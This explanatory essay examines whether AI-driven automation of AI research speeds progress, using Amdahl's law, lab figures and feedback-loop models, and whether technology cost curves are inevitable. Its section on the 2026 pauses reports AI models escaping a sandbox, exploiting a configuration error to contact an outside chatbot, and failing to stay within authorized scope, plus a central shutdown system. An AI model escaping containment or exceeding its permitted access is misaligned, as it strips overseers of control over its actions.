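Ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress only if they can do every step of the work. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a project tenfold and people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is an overall speed-up of about 3.6. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

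1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI does its part almost instantly, research can double its speed every year only if the share of the work left to people halves every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%. AI therefore has to take over rare steps, such as choosing a problem and judging a result, as well as common ones, such as writing code.

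The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of steps, but they could instead test a hundred ideas without thinking hard about which is best. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well.

This is a fair reply where tests need few resources, but AI experiments often need a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily laboratories can replace experiments with more research labour, but their findings were inconclusive. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck,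 AI research cannot advance faster than its hardware for long, however many AI researchers are available.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies that are automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

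Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop), which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other work records.

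The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else sped up, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The index also can't keep doubling, because it is a percentage and two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Anthropic tests each new model by having it make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training runs. The comparison with a researcher is more informative than the speed-up figures alone, but it covers a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

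Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by asking various models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

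OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. People intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents have improved little at high reliability, which also suggests that they still depend on people.

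At Anthropic, too, people have become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on an internal study from October, which found that employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so doubling their speed would shorten a session by only 10%. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. A Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week.

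### How much faster research goes

The overall pace of research has risen much less than the activity. Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

This is compatible with METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast by October as they had been a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR credits about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would mean that AI use alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually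 slow.

In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They and METR could both be right because, by Amdahl's law, doing half the work 12 times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast.

A more direct test is to give agents an entire research question. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using questions from two unpublished papers so the agents could not have seen the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. A run with a different model on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, but the results fit the laboratories' own accounts, in which agents carry out experiments well and people still decide which results to believe.

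In a more favourable example, Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

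### More code than finished software

AI has increased activity most in software, so software is a good place to check whether output rises too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If programmers code 2.8 times as fast but release software only 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release. This inference is rough, because programmers may also have used AI on projects they never meant to release.

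Speed gains may also fade as code accumulates. In a 2025 study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, Hao He and colleagues found that development sped up greatly, but only temporarily. The code became more complex and automatic checks raised more warnings, and both effects lasted. The researchers conclude that these problems later slowed the projects down.

Anthropic's own figures show that the volume of code can grow much faster than productivity. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average volume per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024. The two figures may not be comparable, because an average can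 be much higher than what is typical. But nothing in METR's assessment suggests that research at Anthropic became several times faster between spring and autumn.

### Mathematics and experiments

Mathematics is the field best suited to automated research, because a computer can check the results. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Genewein and colleagues mention both these manuscripts and a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time.

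A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but it does not show that the formal statement means what its author intended, or that anyone needed the theorem. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so people still have to check those. If a specialist took two weeks over each manuscript, all 722 would take about 28 years of work. Until someone has done that work, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much mathematics has advanced, just as a count of papers is a poor measure of knowledge.

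Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to test their ideas in the physical world and wait for the results. Genewein and colleagues also cite AI systems that compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Such a system can produce better candidates to test, but it doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. AI could still increase the number of discoveries, because scientists can run more trials at once, but the additional trials need money and patients, which don't become more available just because computing gets cheaper.

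### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from AI research improving AI could keep speeding up progress even if developers added no people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and test for it in algorithmic efficiency, which has a true zero.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when its cause rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop:

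return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

As with φ, growth accelerates if the product is above 1, is exponential only if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1 unless developers add people or chips. A product below 1 with growing inputs therefore better explains exponential progress in AI.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the effect of extra compute that tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so effort must triple again for the next tripling of efficiency to come as fast as the last. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 7-point gain in capability triples research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

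Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's survey to estimate how much research effort actually rises with each point on the index. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI was not clearly helping engineers at all, to Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and at that rate 7 points would less than double research effort. They conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

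The threshold depends heavily on the yearly rates, which are uncertain. The first row of the table shows the original calculation, and the other rows repeat it with different rates. The 6-fold and 10-fold rates are published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the 5-fold rate is only an illustration.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Gain in effort needed per index point |
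|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

With faster algorithmic progress, a gain of 9% per point would be about enough, but that figure is probably too high. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold, and the survey asked about people's own output, which is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third on a logarithmic scale, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

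Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from spending. Older studies imply that one more index point has the same effect as running about 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the increase in total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half at the higher estimate and nearly all of the budget at the lower one.

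Calculations based on the past two years assume that AI's share of research spending is still low, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, passed its monthly payroll in April and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures don't show that the share has reached half, because customer prices differ from costs and payroll is not the whole research budget, but they do show that the calculations could soon be out of date.

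Even if the loop is strong enough now, it could weaken. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, even eliminating that part's cost would only halve the total. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests that agents do best where testing an idea is cheap, such as improving prompts, and worst in a model's initial training, where testing a change takes long, expensive runs. Some improvements to algorithms may also help only when training uses more compute.

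An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at optimizing algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow much faster than most other knowledge.

Revenue works in the other direction, because more capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to act more slowly. It may already be large within a single company, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 86 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2024. In a summary of the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation very loose and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

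### What measurement would show it

In a self-sustaining loop, each generation of models would increase the pace of research again, without additional staff or chips. A one-time increase is not enough, because if Anthropic continues at 1.9 times its old pace, its progress will have the same shape as before with a shorter doubling time. No company holds staff and chips constant, and Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so researchers have to estimate the effect of the growing inputs and subtract it.

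The choice of unit also affects whether automated AI research appears to sustain itself. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* says that it does if each generation of AI makes a larger improvement to the next than the generation before it made. Steady progress of 15 points a year on the capabilities index fails this test, but the same progress passes when measured in hours of time horizon. Using the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem, but measuring it requires knowing the training compute of recent models, which developers mostly keep secret.

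*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, because benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a full breakdown of spending on staff, experiments and running AI, and for the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found no published data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research.

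The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a laboratory randomly gave some teams more researchers and others more computing. If extra researchers made little difference without extra computing, a million AI researchers would not make much difference either. Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

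## Whether the curves are inevitable

People who call a technological curve inevitable may mean that it fits the past record, that it will continue, or that nobody could stop it. Researchers have tested the first two claims on dozens of technologies. The third is harder to test because people rarely try to stop a technology's progress, but in 2026 two leading AI companies paused some of their own training.

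### Which technologies get a chart

In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest aircraft, which had risen from 6.8 km/h in 1903 to 1,215 km/h. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Was Moore’s Law Inevitable?*, the curve implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years. Most experts thought this absurd, but Sputnik went into orbit in 1957.

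The success is less impressive than it looks. An exponential curve through those two speeds reaches orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, only in 1983, so the Air Force must have drawn a steeper one. The machine that reached that speed was a rocket, which a government had paid for during an arms race. Aeroplanes stopped getting faster. The speed record for jets dates from 1976, and airliners cruise at about 900 km/h, much as the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

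Costs can also stop falling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and American corn. Nuclear electricity, whose cost comes largely from building the plant, had become two or three times as expensive. Coal, which they discuss separately, cost about the same as in 1890.

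The other 53 technologies got cheaper roughly exponentially, so Kurzweil is right that this kind of curve is common. But computing hardware's rate is very unusual. Only five of the 53 (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) got cheaper by 30% a year or more. The other 48 got cheaper by at most about 11% a year, and American milk by only 2%.

Leaving out the failures makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it makes their progress look easier to predict than it was. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would pass the test. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and most of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the price of the chemicals' raw materials.

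### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. In a random walk, next year's change starts from this year's cost, so the effects of shocks last. If costs instead scattered around a trend line, they would return to the line after a bad year.

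To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average change over the past m years. The variance of the error is then approximately

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 12.5 with 40 years of data and 30 with five, so the shorter record makes the typical forecast error about 1.5 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

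They tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on only the latest five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecasting horizon, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because each year's change tends to resemble the previous year's. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found signs that progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to check.

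The table applies their formula, corrected for these runs of good and bad years, to four of their technologies.

| Technology | Years of data | Past fall in cost per year | Forecast cost after ten years (today = 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American milk | 79 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.98 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.08 to 1.6 |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1/150 | 1/1,500 to 1/14 |
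| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 1/4,400 | 1/150,000,000 to 8 |

Under the forecast, transistor costs are very likely to keep falling, but the time it takes for the number of transistors a dollar buys to double could be anywhere from 11 months to 2.6 years. The record for DNA sequencing is so short and erratic that the forecast allows for almost any outcome.

Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013 and roughly 10 to 15 cents about ten years later, which is within the forecast range. But if Milind Shah of Google is right that the cost of a transistor has not fallen since 2012, that outcome had a probability of less than one in ten thousand under the model. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. That seems true across many technologies. For a particular technology, though, knowing that engineers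 are close to a physical limit can be more useful for forecasting than 38 years of data.

Machine intelligence has a much shorter record. METR's fast trend in time horizons began in 2024, so a ten-year forecast would rest on about three years of data. The error in the drift alone would contribute 33 to the bracket, compared with less than 3 for transistors. The past trend is a reasonable guide to the next year or two of AI, but the formula does not support confident forecasts of the 2030s.

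### Progress with time or with production

Whether people can change a curve depends on what drives it. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared two main explanations. They use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = Be^(−rt)

Taken literally, this makes progress "inexorable", because t rises whatever anyone does. The alternative is Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who proposed it in 1936. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units ever produced:

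cost = Bx^(−w)

If w is 0.32, for example, costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. On this account, a product stops getting cheaper if people stop making it.

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast costs best, but Moore's law did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount.

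The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

cost = Bx₀^(−w)e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with r = wg. As long as production grows exponentially, the two laws predict identical costs, so no amount of data can show which is right. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their collection.

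The laws' predictions differ once the growth rate of production changes. The table starts with a product whose output has been doubling every two years and whose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production.

| Output over the next ten years | Cost after ten years, Moore's law | Cost after ten years, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every two years | 33% of today's | 33% of today's |
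| Doubles every year | 33% | 13% |
| Stays at today's level | 33% | 62% |
| Stops | 33% | 100% |

The Second World War provided a test of how much production experience and the passage of time each lower costs, because the US military bought what it needed whatever the price, and its orders rose and then collapsed. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled cost records for more than 500 military products and monthly labour records for ships, aircraft and vehicles. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling. Across all the data, experience and time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs, although the split varied a lot between products.

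People may have had some control over the half that came with time, because it includes everything that happened outside a product's own factories, such as discoveries in other industries that other people had to pay for. The half that came with experience is more direct evidence that a buyer can speed up a technology by ordering more of it. Research spending on chips also suggests that progress depends on what people choose to do, since the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace of Moore's law.

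### The roadmap

Gordon Moore thought his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, produced a roadmap of the improvements the industry needed and when it needed them. Chip makers depend on suppliers of lenses, chemicals and masks, the stencils for printing circuits. A finer mask is of little use until the other parts of the process are ready, so a shared timetable helped everyone invest at the same pace. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes the industry as using Moore's law to plan its research cycles. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the lithography expert Chris Mack concludes that nothing about the law was inevitable, and that engineers and companies kept it going for fear of falling behind.

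Companies also changed the pace deliberately. Moore recalled that when chip makers saw that a new generation arrived every three years, they began to aim for two to get ahead of their competitors. IBM raised the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991. When smaller rivals began to catch up, IBM ordered its engineers to reach 60%. By the late 1990s, competition had pushed the industry's rate above 100%.

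Kelly accepts that money can change the curve's slope, but denies that people's belief in the curve can explain it. Disk density was already growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore published his prediction. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first plotted the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for such a trend. Kelly also cites Kurzweil's curve for computing since 1900, although Nordhaus found hardly any improvement before the 1940s. If belief were enough, investors could have made solar panels and batteries improve as fast as chips.

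Farmer and Lafond found that solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year, so Kelly is wrong that their price did not fall exponentially. But a slower exponential still supports his point that an industry cannot choose any rate it likes. Smaller transistors also ran faster without making the chip hotter, an unusual physical advantage that the roadmap helped companies exploit on schedule. When this effect, known as Dennard scaling, ended, clock speeds stalled, even though the industry had a roadmap and good reason to believe in it.

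### What competition does and doesn't force

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argues that technological progress depends on economic competition, and that people would have to repeal capitalism and every trace of that competition to stop it. A company that stops developing new technology loses to those that continue, so no single decision to stop matters much.

This is a good explanation of why individual companies keep going, but passenger aircraft are a counterexample to the general claim. They stopped getting faster even though airlines in capitalist countries competed fiercely. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel to compete on price, and the US government had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Airlines continued to compete by lowering fares. Competition pushes companies to improve what customers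 will pay for and governments allow, which may not be the quantity a forecaster is tracking.

Competition also doesn't guarantee that the next step will be affordable. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. Over 40 years, that is a thousandfold increase. Companies will pay for new factories only while sales grow enough to justify the expense.

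### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, it halted some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, another model exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

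Kurzweil thought that people's hand "on the plug" was an illusion, but OpenAI has since built something close to a plug. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that must give every research job permission before its model produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops answering within 35 seconds, and if the system breaks down, it blocks every model it controls. The system shows that a company can stop its own models as long as the controls work, but not whether the company would keep them off while a rival caught up.

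Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

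In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead wants to slow development enough for safety work to keep up.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original start date and cannot check when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. The delay was probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because false statements to investors carry legal risks. But it affected a future model, while the products that earn money now came out as usual. OpenAI also kept selling, and in December it agreed to extend access to its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI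 reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

### A few weeks on a curve of many years

Suppose a company's time horizon doubles every four months and all progress stops for six weeks. When work resumes, the horizon is 21% lower than it would have been. If growth then continues at the old rate, the company reaches every later milestone six weeks late. On a chart covering several years, the pause is narrower than the usual gap between two models. Anthropic's loss should be smaller than this, because its smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News.

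If the company stopped for six weeks every year, its average doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to about 4.5. Even this change would be hard to detect, since published estimates already range from about 3 months to 4.5. The curve's unchanged shape therefore cannot show that pauses have no effect.

The pauses count against the strongest version of inevitability, in which human decisions make no difference. They provide little evidence on whether a long slowdown is possible. Testing that would require several leading companies to pause for at least a few doubling times, and researchers to watch what happened afterwards. If progress jumped back to the old trend line, the pause would have changed little, perhaps because ideas had accumulated in the meantime. If progress resumed from where it had stopped, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the delay would be permanent.

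Shortages can slow growth without anyone deciding to slow it. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had AI chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with power. Memory chips also became scarce as manufacturers switched to making the kind that AI chips need. Memory used to get about 36% cheaper each year. If its price doubled in one year instead, it would take another two and a half years at the old rate to fall to the price expected for the end of that year. But high prices also encourage manufacturers to build factories, so a shortage is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

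Investors have shown little sign of wanting a slowdown. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market flotation on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the decision.

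A standing rule could affect the slope more than a single pause would. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation took four months to build the next and all work stopped during the wait, the longer wait would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. In practice, people and older models would keep working, so the effect would be smaller.

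Governments have not agreed to anything of this kind. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The safety accord that he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary. This makes a long slowdown unlikely for now, but a later government could reverse the political decision not to slow down, as Congress and the airlines' regulators reversed course on supersonic flight.
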